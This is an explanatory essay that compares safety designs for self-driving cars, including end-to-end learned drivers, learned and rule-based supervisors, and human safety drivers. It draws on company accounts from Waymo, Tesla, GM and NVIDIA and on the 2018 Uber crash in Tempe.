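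If the driving model becomes ten times better and the supervisor stays the same, the supervisor prevents only one accident per million kilometres but still brakes needlessly 100 times. It then does net harm if more than one in a hundred of those needless stops causes an equally bad crash. A supervisor that was useful with a mediocre driver can therefore do more harm than good once the driver improves. This is a strong argument for improving the driver first, but it depends on how rarely the model errs and how often needless braking injures somebody, both of which are hard to measure. It also doesn't rule out a supervisor with very few false alarms, such as one that acts only at extreme limits.

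### How the model learns to drive

Tesla's model receives video from eight cameras, along with sound, the car's speed and the route. Elluswamy puts 30 seconds of this input at about two billion tokens, the small units of data that a neural network processes. The model turns this input into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking, 36 times a second. That allows 18 commands in the half second available in the motorway conflict described earlier. Each calculation takes a predictable amount of time, which is an advantage over conventional code that follows different branches in different situations.

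Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that training usually has two stages. In the first, imitation learning, the model is given recordings of competent human driving and predicts what the driver did next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, for example the average squared distance between the predicted path and the driver's. The model learns ordinary habits this way, such as where to sit in a lane and when to give way.

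Most recorded driving is uneventful. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving every day, so the company collects only what its software flags as interesting, such as a passing fire engine or a driver doing something different from what the model predicted.

A model that learns by imitating human drivers has few examples of rare events, and people may react to those events inconsistently. Small errors can also build up, because a model that drifts towards the kerb is in a situation that recordings of good drivers seldom include. A low imitation error can therefore be misleading. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) points out that very simple models with no sensor input have beaten leading systems on a benchmark that scored only the distance from the human driver's path. Such models can do well because, on most of the road, a car can simply continue as before.

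The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model drives, usually in simulation, and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. Training adjusts it to increase its expected total reward. Because the model is now trained on outcomes, it can in principle become safer than the people it first imitated.

The size of the rewards and penalties determines how much risk the model learns to take. Suppose it earns one point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 1,000 points for a collision. To gain another 100 metres, it comes out ahead on average by taking any collision risk below one in 1,000. A penalty of a million points lowers that threshold to one in a million, but the model may then fail to enter a busy junction. Engineers make a similar decision when they choose the braking values in a following-distance rule. Anyone can read those values, but the trained model's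 risk limit isn't written anywhere in the model.

Reinforcement learning requires closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated world responds to the model's actions. Tesla's simulator is a second neural network that generates the next camera images from the recent ones and the latest steering and pedal commands. The driving model reacts to these images, the simulator generates the next ones, and the cycle repeats. The simulator can be trained on good or bad driving because it only has to predict what follows from an action. Tesla can then penalise the driving model for simulated collisions, which it detects with a model or with explicit checks.

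Other builders have the model output a path for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller specific to the vehicle turns into steering and braking. Sural and Rajkumar describe this as the usual choice in recent research. A path is also easier to supervise, because a checker can compare all of it with the road before the car follows it. If the model outputs only a single steering command, the checker must first calculate where the car will go.

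"End-to-end" describes how a system is trained and does not always mean one opaque network. Training signals can pass through several modules, as they do at Waymo. In launch text reproduced in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, Waabi says its software is modular and produces intermediate results that people can interpret.

### Putting safety inside the model

Besides using rewards, engineers can build safety into a learned driver by adding penalties to the imitation stage and by guiding the choice of path while the car is driving. Sural and Rajkumar did both in DriveSafer, a research system published in May 2026.

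They started from DiffusionDrive, an existing model that takes camera and lidar data. It begins with a few typical paths, adds random noise and refines them in two steps. Sural and Rajkumar found that many of its worst failures broke physical constraints or basic safety requirements. They added three penalties to its training:

L = L_base + λ₁·L_road + λ₂·L_near + λ₃·L_jerk

L_base is the original training error. L_road is the share of predicted positions that lie outside the drivable area. L_near grows when the path comes too close to another road user, and L_jerk grows when acceleration changes too abruptly. The λ values set how much each penalty counts.

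The second penalty adds max(0, D − d) for each nearby road user at each moment, where d is the distance to that road user and D is a chosen threshold. If D were 2 m, passing at 3 m would add nothing and passing at 1.5 m would add 0.5. This penalty makes dangerous paths less likely, but the model can still choose one if it improves the rest of the score enough.

Guidance works on the finished model. At motorway speed a four-second path can be 100 metres long, so a shift of one metre may be enough to make it safe. DriveSafer creates variations of the model's top-ranked path by changing heading and speed by 5% and moving the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second- and third-ranked paths, scores the alternatives against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and selects the safest.

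Sural and Rajkumar tested the system on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded city traffic. A path scores zero if the car hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or clearly departs from the intended direction.

| Result | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a score of zero | 653 | 340 |
| Scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
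| Collision score (100 is best) | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Time-to-collision score (100 is best) | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Overall score (100 is best) | 88.1 | 90.3 |

Zero scores fell by 48%, and most of that improvement seems to come from keeping the car on the road. The two scores that concern other road users hardly changed, probably because a map shows where the road is, but the car still has to predict what a pedestrian will do next.

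The improvement also requires a map and the car's position to within a lane. Wayve advertises driving without high-definition maps, and Tesla doesn't use them either, so neither could copy the method unchanged. DriveSafer hasn't driven on a road, and in NAVSIM other road users don't react to what the car does. Even so, 340 zero scores in 12,146 deliberately difficult scenes is far too many for a system that would be solely responsible for safety.

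DriveSafer supports the builders in that safety measures designed together with the model halved its worst failures and improved its progress along the route. But it also gives their opponents some support. Sural and Rajkumar write that simple rule-based planners can easily avoid many of these failures. Their scoring step is also effectively a supervisor, because it changes the model's output while the model runs. Its supervision is limited, since it picks the best available path and has no fallback manoeuvre if all of them are dangerous.

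### How learned drivers fail, and what the builders reply

Unfamiliar conditions are the most obvious danger. Mobileye, which sells a competing system, has argued that end-to-end models might reach a few hours between failures but that each tenfold improvement after that gets harder. It wrote this when a live demonstration suggested that Tesla's system failed about once an hour. The systems have improved since, but rare events remain a problem.

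Kendall replies that every drive contains something new, so a safe driver must be able to handle situations absent from its training data. For this reason, Wayve trains on many countries, vehicles and sensor arrangements, and uses simulators to recombine what it has recorded. The company tested its model in 90 cities within three months, and it had no training data from some of them, such as Varese in Italy. In Highways News' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*, Waabi's chief executive similarly says that the company's truck drove flawlessly in its first real rain without any training on wet roads. Both claims come from the companies, and one good drive in the rain cannot establish a low failure rate. Wayve has also worked with researchers on a more testable answer, a framework for examining the datasets behind self-driving systems, according to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI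 with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025).

A model can also learn the wrong cause. In the standard example, a dashboard lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. If the lamp is visible in the recordings, a model may learn to brake when the lamp is on. It will predict the recordings very well but fail on the road, because the lamp stays off until something else applies the brakes. Elluswamy acknowledges that a network can find all kinds of misleading correlations among two billion tokens. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes a critic, Muñoz, who thinks end-to-end models are more prone to such shortcuts than modular ones and calls locating the source of an error "just short of impossible".

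Tesla replies that engineers can have the same network produce other outputs, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. These outputs help with debugging, because a reconstruction that lacks a pedestrian immediately reveals a perception error. But a correct reconstruction does not prove that the decision to brake depended on it, and a plausible explanation may not describe the real cause. Kendall goes further and calls it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so interpretable that engineers could trace an outcome to one line of code.

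Retraining can also make the model worse in situations the update wasn't meant to change. An update that teaches the model to give cyclists more room changes parameters it also uses elsewhere, so it may handle roundabouts less well. With separate modules, engineers can at least test the part they changed. To address this risk, Tesla replays old failures in its simulator. In one example, an earlier model drove too close to a pedestrian with a dog, and the new one moved over in good time.

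The replay left out a stop sign that had been in the original scene. Elluswamy said the sign was not the important detail there, which is reasonable in a test about a pedestrian, but the omission shows that a learned simulator can alter a test without warning. Tests built only from old failures also cannot reveal a new kind of mistake, so Tesla adds invented scenarios, for instance by making a nearby vehicle cut across the car's path.

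### What companies claim and what outsiders have seen

Much of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7% (Tech Brew, 2025) and has called on competitors to publish theirs. Average realism matters less than realism in the rare scenes where a truck might crash. By Tesla's figures, its supervised system appears about seven times safer than the average US driver, but Nebot and Berrio Perez put the advantage at 1.7 times when they compare it with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. Even that comparison is weak evidence of how safe the model would be alone, because a person was supervising it.

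Independent observers have had much less evidence to examine. In December 2025 Dickmann, an engineering consultant, rode in a Wayve test car near Stuttgart at the company's invitation. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) reports that the car drove smoothly on a motorway at 120 km/h and through narrow old streets. At a tight left turn it slowed early, kept right and let an oncoming van pass. Dickmann prepared to intervene several times but found no need to.

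Dickmann's praise is somewhat more credible because he arrived sceptical and his background is in radar, which the car used sparingly. But it was based on a single supervised drive, without heavy rain, snow or low sun, and he took no measurements. He also had too little time to discuss in depth how Wayve would build a safety case for an opaque model. He expects such questions to be the hardest for end-to-end systems.

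### Whether the builders drive without a separate safety layer

Wayve does not appear to rely on its learned driver alone for safety. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram of its architecture and an "Emergency Reflex" in one of its articles, but no details of how the sub-system works. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a product that combines Wayve's driving software with a chip and active safety systems. Wayve has also advertised for an engineer to decide how to split safety requirements between components and to integrate safety-critical systems from other companies. Kendall says that adding data will not make a model's hallucinations disappear, and that the architecture has to be safe by design. His objection to hybrids therefore leaves room for additional systems, as long as the safety architecture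 remains driven by data.

Waabi also relies on more than its model. Its *Redefining safety* describes several layers of redundancy in hardware and software, and a minimal-risk manoeuvre if a fault occurs. A functional insufficiency, such as the model misreading the scene while running without a fault, might not trigger that manoeuvre. Waabi was still testing its trucks with a human safety observer on board in 2026, according to Raptor Group's *Waabi scales autonomous driving beyond highways with AI-powered trucks*.

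Tesla comes closest to relying on the learned driver alone. Elluswamy describes a single network from sensors to control commands, and neither of his talks mentions a separate layer that can overrule it. Tesla may still have one, since a talk about AI research may leave out conventional safeguards. In most Teslas the driver supervises the system, but in early 2026 Tesla began offering the public rides in Austin with no one supervising from inside the car. Nebot and Berrio Perez mention that during the earlier trials remote operators could watch the vehicles and potentially intervene, though they could hardly have done so within half a second.

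## The case for an AI supervisor held inside fixed limits

Waymo also drives with large learned models, but a separate system on board, which Waymo says also uses AI, checks each path before the car follows it. Supporters of such a mixed design accept that fixed limits cover only dangers somebody has written down, and that a learned driver sometimes makes mistakes nobody predicted. The design adds a learned supervisor to look for dangers outside the limits, and uses the limits to restrict both the driving model and the supervisor.

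### From a proposed path to an accepted one

Companies publish few details of their systems, so the steps below describe a simplified version.

1. The driving model proposes a path, such as the positions and speeds it plans for the next four seconds.
2. The supervisor predicts where other road users may go and estimates how dangerous the path is. It can request a slower version.
3. Conventional code compares the path, including any change the supervisor requested, with fixed limits such as the minimum following distance, the grip of the tyres and the edge of the road.
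4. The car follows the path, follows a corrected version or starts a fallback manoeuvre.

The fixed limits come after the supervisor because, if the supervisor acted last, nothing would stop it from turning a safe path into a dangerous one. The whole cycle also has to be fast. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 3.3 m during a check that takes a tenth of a second.

Engineers must also decide whether the supervisor corrects the path or replaces it, as spacecraft designers do. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes "recovery" guardrails, which step in to prevent a specific violation, such as a collision, and "reversionary" guardrails, which switch to another controller that can complete the mission. It also describes a device that changes the autonomous controller's input instead of its output. In a car, this could mean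 giving the driving model a lower target speed and letting it plan again. This would probably be smoother than a sudden correction, but it works only if the model keeps to the new target.

The supervisor's authority can depend on whether the fixed limits confirm its concern. The table below shows one possible arrangement.

| Learned supervisor | Fixed limits | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | No conflict | Follows the proposed path |
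| Concern | No conflict | Slows gently, up to a set braking rate |
| No concern | Conflict | Brakes as hard as the limits require |
| Concern | Conflict | Brakes as hard as the limits require, or starts a fallback manoeuvre |

In this arrangement the supervisor can make the car more cautious, but it can't brake hard by itself or approve a path outside the limits. The cap on braking makes each false alarm less dangerous, so engineers can let the supervisor react to weaker signs of danger.

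### A ball with no child in sight

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h along a street lined with parked cars. A ball rolls out 40 m ahead and crosses the lane in just over a second. The car will take almost three seconds to get there, so the ball will be gone by then. No child is visible. Under a distance rule, there is no conflict, because nothing will be in the car's way.

A supervisor trained on enough street scenes may have learned that children run after balls. When a ball crosses the road ahead, the supervisor slows the car from 50 km/h at 3 m/s², which most drivers behind can handle. Two seconds later, the car is travelling at 28 km/h and is 18 m from where the ball crossed when a child runs out there. Even with a half-second delay, braking at 6 m/s² stops the car about 9 m short of the child. If the car had kept to 50 km/h, it would have been only 12 m away when the child appeared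 and, with the same delay and braking, would have hit the child at about 41 km/h.

If no child appears, the car speeds up again and its passengers lose about one second, so the braking cap does little harm here. The cap would be far more dangerous if a child were already in the road and the driving model had failed to detect them, because stopping from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 32 m. In that case the car depends on the fixed limits to detect an obstacle and brake harder.

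Supporters of fixed protection can reasonably reply that engineers could make the car pass every row of parked cars at 30 km/h, since Responsibility-Sensitive Safety already requires cars to take care where visibility is limited. That would also protect a child who runs out without a ball appearing first, which the learned supervisor might not do. It would add about 48 seconds to each kilometre of such streets. A rule that slows the car only for balls would avoid most of the delay, but the car would need a learned detector to recognise the ball, and engineers would also have to anticipate dogs, scooters and opening car doors.

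The driving model may also slow for the ball on its own. The supervisor adds safety only when it detects something the driving model has missed or failed to act on, so it is useful to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives a similar example, a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, but driving past would be unwise. Waymo says a vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text, can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The example shows why a car benefits from knowing what objects mean, but the model is part of the driving system, so the example doesn't show that Waymo's supervisor has this knowledge.

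### Waymo's validation layer

The fullest public description of Waymo's supervisor is short and appears in the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo describes an independent, AI-based "validation layer" on board the car that monitors every path the driving software proposes. The layer checks each path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo considers this arrangement non-negotiable for driverless cars operating at scale.

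Its reason is that people cannot easily tell how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the post and is Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot start over the way a chatbot can. He said that pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the argument also suits Waymo commercially, because strict safety standards would favour the company with the longest record. Waymo hasn't published the comparison behind his statement, so outsiders cannot tell how far short those systems fell.

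Nor does Waymo disclose which part of the validation layer is learned and which is fixed. Its description fits at least three designs:

- Conventional code enforces the limits, but learned perception supplies the positions and speeds it uses.
- A learned model estimates the risk of a collision, while conventional code enforces separate limits for physics and traffic law.
- A neural network has learned to recognise paths that break the limits.

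These designs would need very different safety cases. Engineers can prove that a layer written in conventional code rejects every path that breaks a stated limit, provided that its inputs are correct. If the layer is a network that has learned to recognise violations, they can only measure how often it does so, which means that even fixed limits would be enforced only with some probability.

Waymo also doesn't explain what happens after the layer rejects a path, or whether the learned part can overrule the fixed part. After a rejection, the car might choose another path from the driving model, adjust the rejected one or stop. The company gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes, how often it is wrong or how many dangerous paths it misses.

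The validation layer may also not be fully independent of the driving software it checks. Waymo's driving software turns sensor data into a learned internal description that only the software can use, and into structured information that engineers can read, such as objects and the layout of the road. Waymo says the structured information makes safety validation possible while the car is driving, and its co-chief executive, Dolgov, said the same on the podcast Cheeky Pint. According to Waymo, the model that generates the path also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The validation layer may have other sources, but it seems to receive at least some of its information from the system it checks. If that system leaves out a pedestrian, the layer may not detect the omission unless it processes the sensor data separately.

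### Waymo's Critic

Waymo has a second AI system for evaluating driving, called the Critic. The validation layer works on board and can block a path before the car follows it, while the Critic analyses recorded and simulated driving to find behaviour that engineers should correct. It assesses comfort and smoothness as well as safety and compliance with traffic law. Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles each week and tens of billions in simulation, which frees its engineers to work on the most difficult cases.

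When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives and uses them to train the driving model. It then tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. The Critic also helps set rewards in reinforcement learning. Waymo says it deploys a new version only after it has used its safety framework to confirm that there is no unreasonable risk.

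The Critic can prevent the next version of the software from repeating a mistake, but it cannot stop a car that is about to hit someone. Its own mistakes can also spread. If the Critic wrongly approves of passing cyclists too closely, training may teach every car in the fleet to do so, and the same Critic may then approve the result. An on-board supervisor with separately written limits could still catch the behaviour.

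Waymo writes that without a strong Critic, its driver risks "grading its own homework". But the driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from one foundation model, a large general model that Waymo adapts to each task. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that all three need a similar understanding of how road users behave. Sharing a model makes development efficient, but the Critic may inherit the driver's blind spots. Waymo says it also uses expert human judgement.

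The models that best understand a driving scene can't serve as an on-board supervisor that must answer within a tenth of a second. Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them. The company also says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. They can offer hints about a police officer's hand signals, but a faster system has to control the car.

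### GM's guardrails and NVIDIA's second stack

Pratik Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, describes the company's related design in *Compound AI*. A learned system produces the path, and guardrails act directly on it to enforce physical limits, drivable space and safety margins. The learned system also produces a readable list of tracked objects and a map, which the guardrails can use.

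Agarwal argues that the simpler approach of putting guardrails around an ordinary end-to-end model improves safety, but leaves the model hard to inspect and validate and still in need of a great deal of data. GM therefore builds some of the structure into the driving system. During training, for example, it can use the tracked objects to reward progress and penalise collisions. Agarwal's criticism of guardrails as a complete solution is fair, but he gives no test results showing how much GM's additions help.

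GM calls its guardrails "analytical" and does not describe a learned supervisor, so its design is closer to fixed protection than Waymo's appears to be. But the guardrails rely on learned perception to detect what is on the road, so they can't protect a pedestrian the perception system fails to detect.

The chip company NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz separate the two sides further. NVIDIA describes a learned end-to-end system that does the main driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a conventional "safety stack" (a complete set of driving software) running in parallel. NVIDIA says the conventional stack has its own perception and planning and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. It could therefore detect an object that the end-to-end system has missed, which GM's guardrails could not do if they relied only on the shared list.

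Accounts differ on how the two stacks interact. Ksenia Se, who writes for the newsletter Turing Post, rode in the car with NVIDIA's head of automotive, Ali Kani. In her example, a sign forbids turning right on red, but the learned stack may detect a gap and propose the turn, which the conventional stack then blocks. TechInformed (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a larger role for the conventional stack, in which a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. Both accounts may be right, with the conventional stack sometimes blocking a single manoeuvre and sometimes taking over the driving.

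The evaluator is the part that most resembles an AI supervisor, but NVIDIA doesn't say in these accounts whether it is learned. This matters because a learned model can be confident and wrong. If the evaluator switches only when the driving model's confidence is low, it will miss that model's confident errors. It would be more useful if it also compared the proposed path with what the conventional stack perceives.

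In its safety report, NVIDIA describes research closer to the learned supervisor in the ball example. The company is exploring whether models that predict how a scene will develop can distinguish harmless anomalies from those that require fail-safe behaviour. It also recommends combining generative AI with guardrails and good uncertainty estimates.

| | Waymo | GM | NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|---|
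| What checks the path | AI-based validation layer | Analytical guardrails | Conventional driving stack and an evaluator |
| Learned part of the check | Some, not specified | Learned perception supplies objects and a map | Not specified for the evaluator |
| Response to a conflict | A "hard backstop", with no details | Guardrails constrain the path | Blocks an action or takes over |
| Intended use | Driverless taxis | Driver assistance to driverless cars | Driver assistance, with driverless taxis planned |

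The CLA offers only limited evidence about whether this arrangement could replace a human supervisor. Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius called it "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). The driver remains responsible. Se found the ride smooth and impressive but noticed hesitation and some braking for no apparent reason. A driver can press the accelerator after a needless stop and brake if both stacks miss something.

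A driverless car needs more from both stacks. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a planned S-Class robotaxi that keeps the two-stack design and adds backup computing and a mix of cameras, radar and lidar. The extra hardware can keep the car running when a part fails, but it doesn't settle which stack is right when both are working and disagree.

### Whether the supervisor needs a supervisor

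Critics of the mixed design argue that it repeats the verification problem instead of solving it. If engineers cannot verify the driving model because it is a large neural network, they cannot verify a supervisor that is also a neural network. A third network to check the supervisor would have the same weakness. On this view, the manufacturer has added more software it cannot verify and has no grounds for calling it a safety system.

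Supporters reply that the supervisor has a narrower task, because the driving model has to find a good path among many, while the supervisor only has to decide whether one path is acceptable. Sha's sorting program relies on the same logic, but checking that a list is in order doesn't require knowing how to sort it. A supervisor that assesses a path through a busy junction has to predict what everyone else will do, and Dolgov describes interaction with other road users as a central difficulty of driving. The supervisor may therefore need as much understanding as the driving model, even though its output is simpler.

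A narrow task makes testing easier. Engineers can show the supervisor thousands of paths known to be dangerous and count how many it accepts. If it rejects all 300 paths in a representative sample, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such paths. Engineers can create 300 dangerous paths in simulation in an afternoon, while a driving model that makes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 km would have to drive about 30 million km to produce that many on the road.

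It is difficult to make deliberately faulty test paths representative of the driving model's real mistakes. A path that an engineer has altered to head towards a pedestrian may be much easier to reject than one the model chose because it misread the scene. Retraining can also change the model's mistakes, so engineers would have to keep collecting real ones and repeat the test after each update.

Limiting the supervisor's authority is the stronger reply. If the supervisor can only slow the car, at no more than 3 m/s², engineers don't have to understand the network to know the most it can do. They have to verify the code that enforces the cap, but that code is small and conventional. They must also show that the worst permitted action is tolerable in traffic, even if the supervisor repeats it at random. Capping the deceleration wouldn't be enough, because a car that slowed every few seconds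 or stopped on a motorway would still be dangerous. The code would also have to limit how long and how often the supervisor may intervene.

A cap on the supervisor works for false alarms but not for missed dangers, because it can't make the supervisor react to a child it has failed to notice. In that case the car relies on its driving model and fixed limits, so it is no less safe than it would be without a supervisor. This is true only if the manufacturer hasn't weakened anything else because it was counting on the supervisor. If it releases a less reliable driving model because it assumes the supervisor will catch 99% of the model's mistakes, it needs evidence for that figure.

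The objection therefore holds against only some uses of a learned supervisor. A manufacturer can justify adding one as extra protection by showing that its interventions do little harm. If the safety case depends on the supervisor catching mistakes, the manufacturer also has to show how often it catches them, and the fixed limits are not evidence of that.

### What the limits cannot do

Even a perfectly programmed limit depends on its inputs and assumptions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of systems that approve or block the actions of robots and vehicles, names three conditions that weaken formal guarantees. Each has a simple equivalent in a car.

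- **Old information.** At 30 m/s, a measurement that is 0.2 seconds old makes the gap to a stopped lorry look 6 m longer than it is.
- **A wrong model of how the car moves.** If the checker assumes braking at 8 m/s², it expects to stop from 30 m/s in 56 m. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 90 m.
- **A mismatch between the checked action and the real one.** A checker may approve a path that passes 20 cm from a parked car, but the steering may follow that path only to within 30 cm.

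The review treats guardrails as one layer of protection alongside sound model design, reliable perception, backup hardware, human oversight and good organisational processes. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a paper on AI guardrails by safety researchers there, asks more broadly whether the concept is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. For a car, "the system has guardrails" is too vague to support a safety case. The manufacturer has to state which hazard each limit addresses, what information the limit depends on and what the car does when that information is missing.

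Traffic law is particularly awkward to use as a fixed limit because, unlike the laws of physics, it has exceptions. A police officer may wave a car through a red light, and a driver may have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. If the fixed limits always forbid these actions, the car may block the road or disobey the officer. If the learned supervisor can waive the limits, it could misread a hand gesture and send the car through a red light into crossing traffic. A manufacturer could allow a waiver only at walking pace and when the way is clear under the fixed distance limits, or it could require a person to approve the waiver. Waymo says that its validation layer checks traffic law and that its vision-language model helps to interpret police signals, but it doesn't say what the car does when the two conflict.

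## The case for keeping a person as the supervisor

Supporters of human supervision want a person's general knowledge available whenever the software meets something its builders did not foresee. For example, most drivers know what to do when a police officer waves them through a red light, though few have ever practised it, because they can draw on what they know about police officers, accidents and other people. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, calls human oversight an "immutable" requirement for safety-critical systems and describes two forms of it. A human in the loop must decide before the system can act, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can override it. Only the second form suits steering and braking, because nobody can approve dozens of commands a second.

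Unlike a driving model, a human driver can also answer for what happened by explaining a decision, losing a licence or facing a court. But the driver need not carry all the blame. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash.

Human supervision also gives society time to learn how the software fails while someone is there to catch the failures. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a driver who said his Tesla did not slow for a moving train at a foggy railway crossing, and that he swerved at the last moment. If his account is right, he prevented a crash that would probably have been fatal, and he alerted others to the weakness by reporting it.

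All of this depends on a driver who is paying attention and has time to act.

### Why watching is harder than driving

Drivers have to keep looking at the road while steering because they constantly make small corrections, but when they supervise a reliable system, they can look away for a minute and usually nothing happens. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes this as a change from operating the system to supervising it, and cites an estimate that 60% of new vehicles sold in 2025 would have partial automation.

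McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, attribute the problem to too little mental work. Motorway driving is monotonous, and partial automation takes away most of what kept the driver busy. The driver then becomes less vigilant, and so less able to respond when the car fails to deal with a threat.

Drivers' attention can fall quickly when the car does part of the driving. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017) reports a simulator study in which volunteers drove on a rural road with little oncoming traffic and no other vehicle in their lane. Researchers used scalp electrodes to measure N1 and P3, two brain responses that psychologists use to study attention. They found that drivers gave less attention to the task even during short periods of partial automation, so long hours and tiredness cannot fully explain the drop. However,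 the simulated road was duller than most real roads, and a weaker brain response does not necessarily mean that a driver would miss a hazard.

Experiments on how drivers take back control are also limited by their size. *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* tested 40 drivers aged 22 to 69 in a simulator with a traffic-jam system. A group that size can give a fair idea of the typical reaction, but safety depends on the slowest drivers. Even if all 40 people in such an experiment took over in time, engineers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7% of similar drivers would fail, which is far too weak a result for a feature that millions of people use.

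Better automation can make the supervisor worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and its wary driver misses one in 100, so one mistake goes uncaught every 100,000 km. If an update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, a mistake goes uncaught every 50,000 km. That is twice as often as before, even though the software has improved and the driver has good reason to trust it more.

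### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and one employee sat at the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, reconstructed the final seconds before the crash. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

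| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
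| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her early, when she was about 107 m away. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never tracked her as one object moving steadily across the road. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered such pedestrians and their training covered them.

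The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking more abruptly than a set limit allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber intended this delay to give time to rule out a false alarm or for the operator to take over, but the car did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun. The car travelled about 19 m during that second. Afterwards, it still could not avoid the crash within the braking limits. Uber had designed the car to sound an alarm and slow gently in that case, not to brake hard just to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

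Volvo's own emergency braking, a working automatic supervisor, might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving and left the job to a person. The two companies feared that the radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. In a later simulation by Volvo, the standard system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked.

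### What the safety driver was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. Her final long glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

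An attentive driver could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and she was then in plain view under the streetlights. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before reaching her. A person had enough time to correct the software here, which supports the case for human supervision, although the person Uber relied on was not watching.

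The Uber operator's lapse could happen to other trained supervisors. She had completed a three-week training course, received a performance award from Uber a few months before the crash, and travelled the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Fortune (2019) adds that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

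The operator's response to an alert earlier in the trip is more encouraging. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was handing back control, and she took over three seconds later, while the show was streaming. But the alarm for the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The three seconds also measure only how quickly she took control, which is a poor guide to how long she would have needed to understand a hazard.

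Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also removed the one-second suppression in stages and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. The company told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

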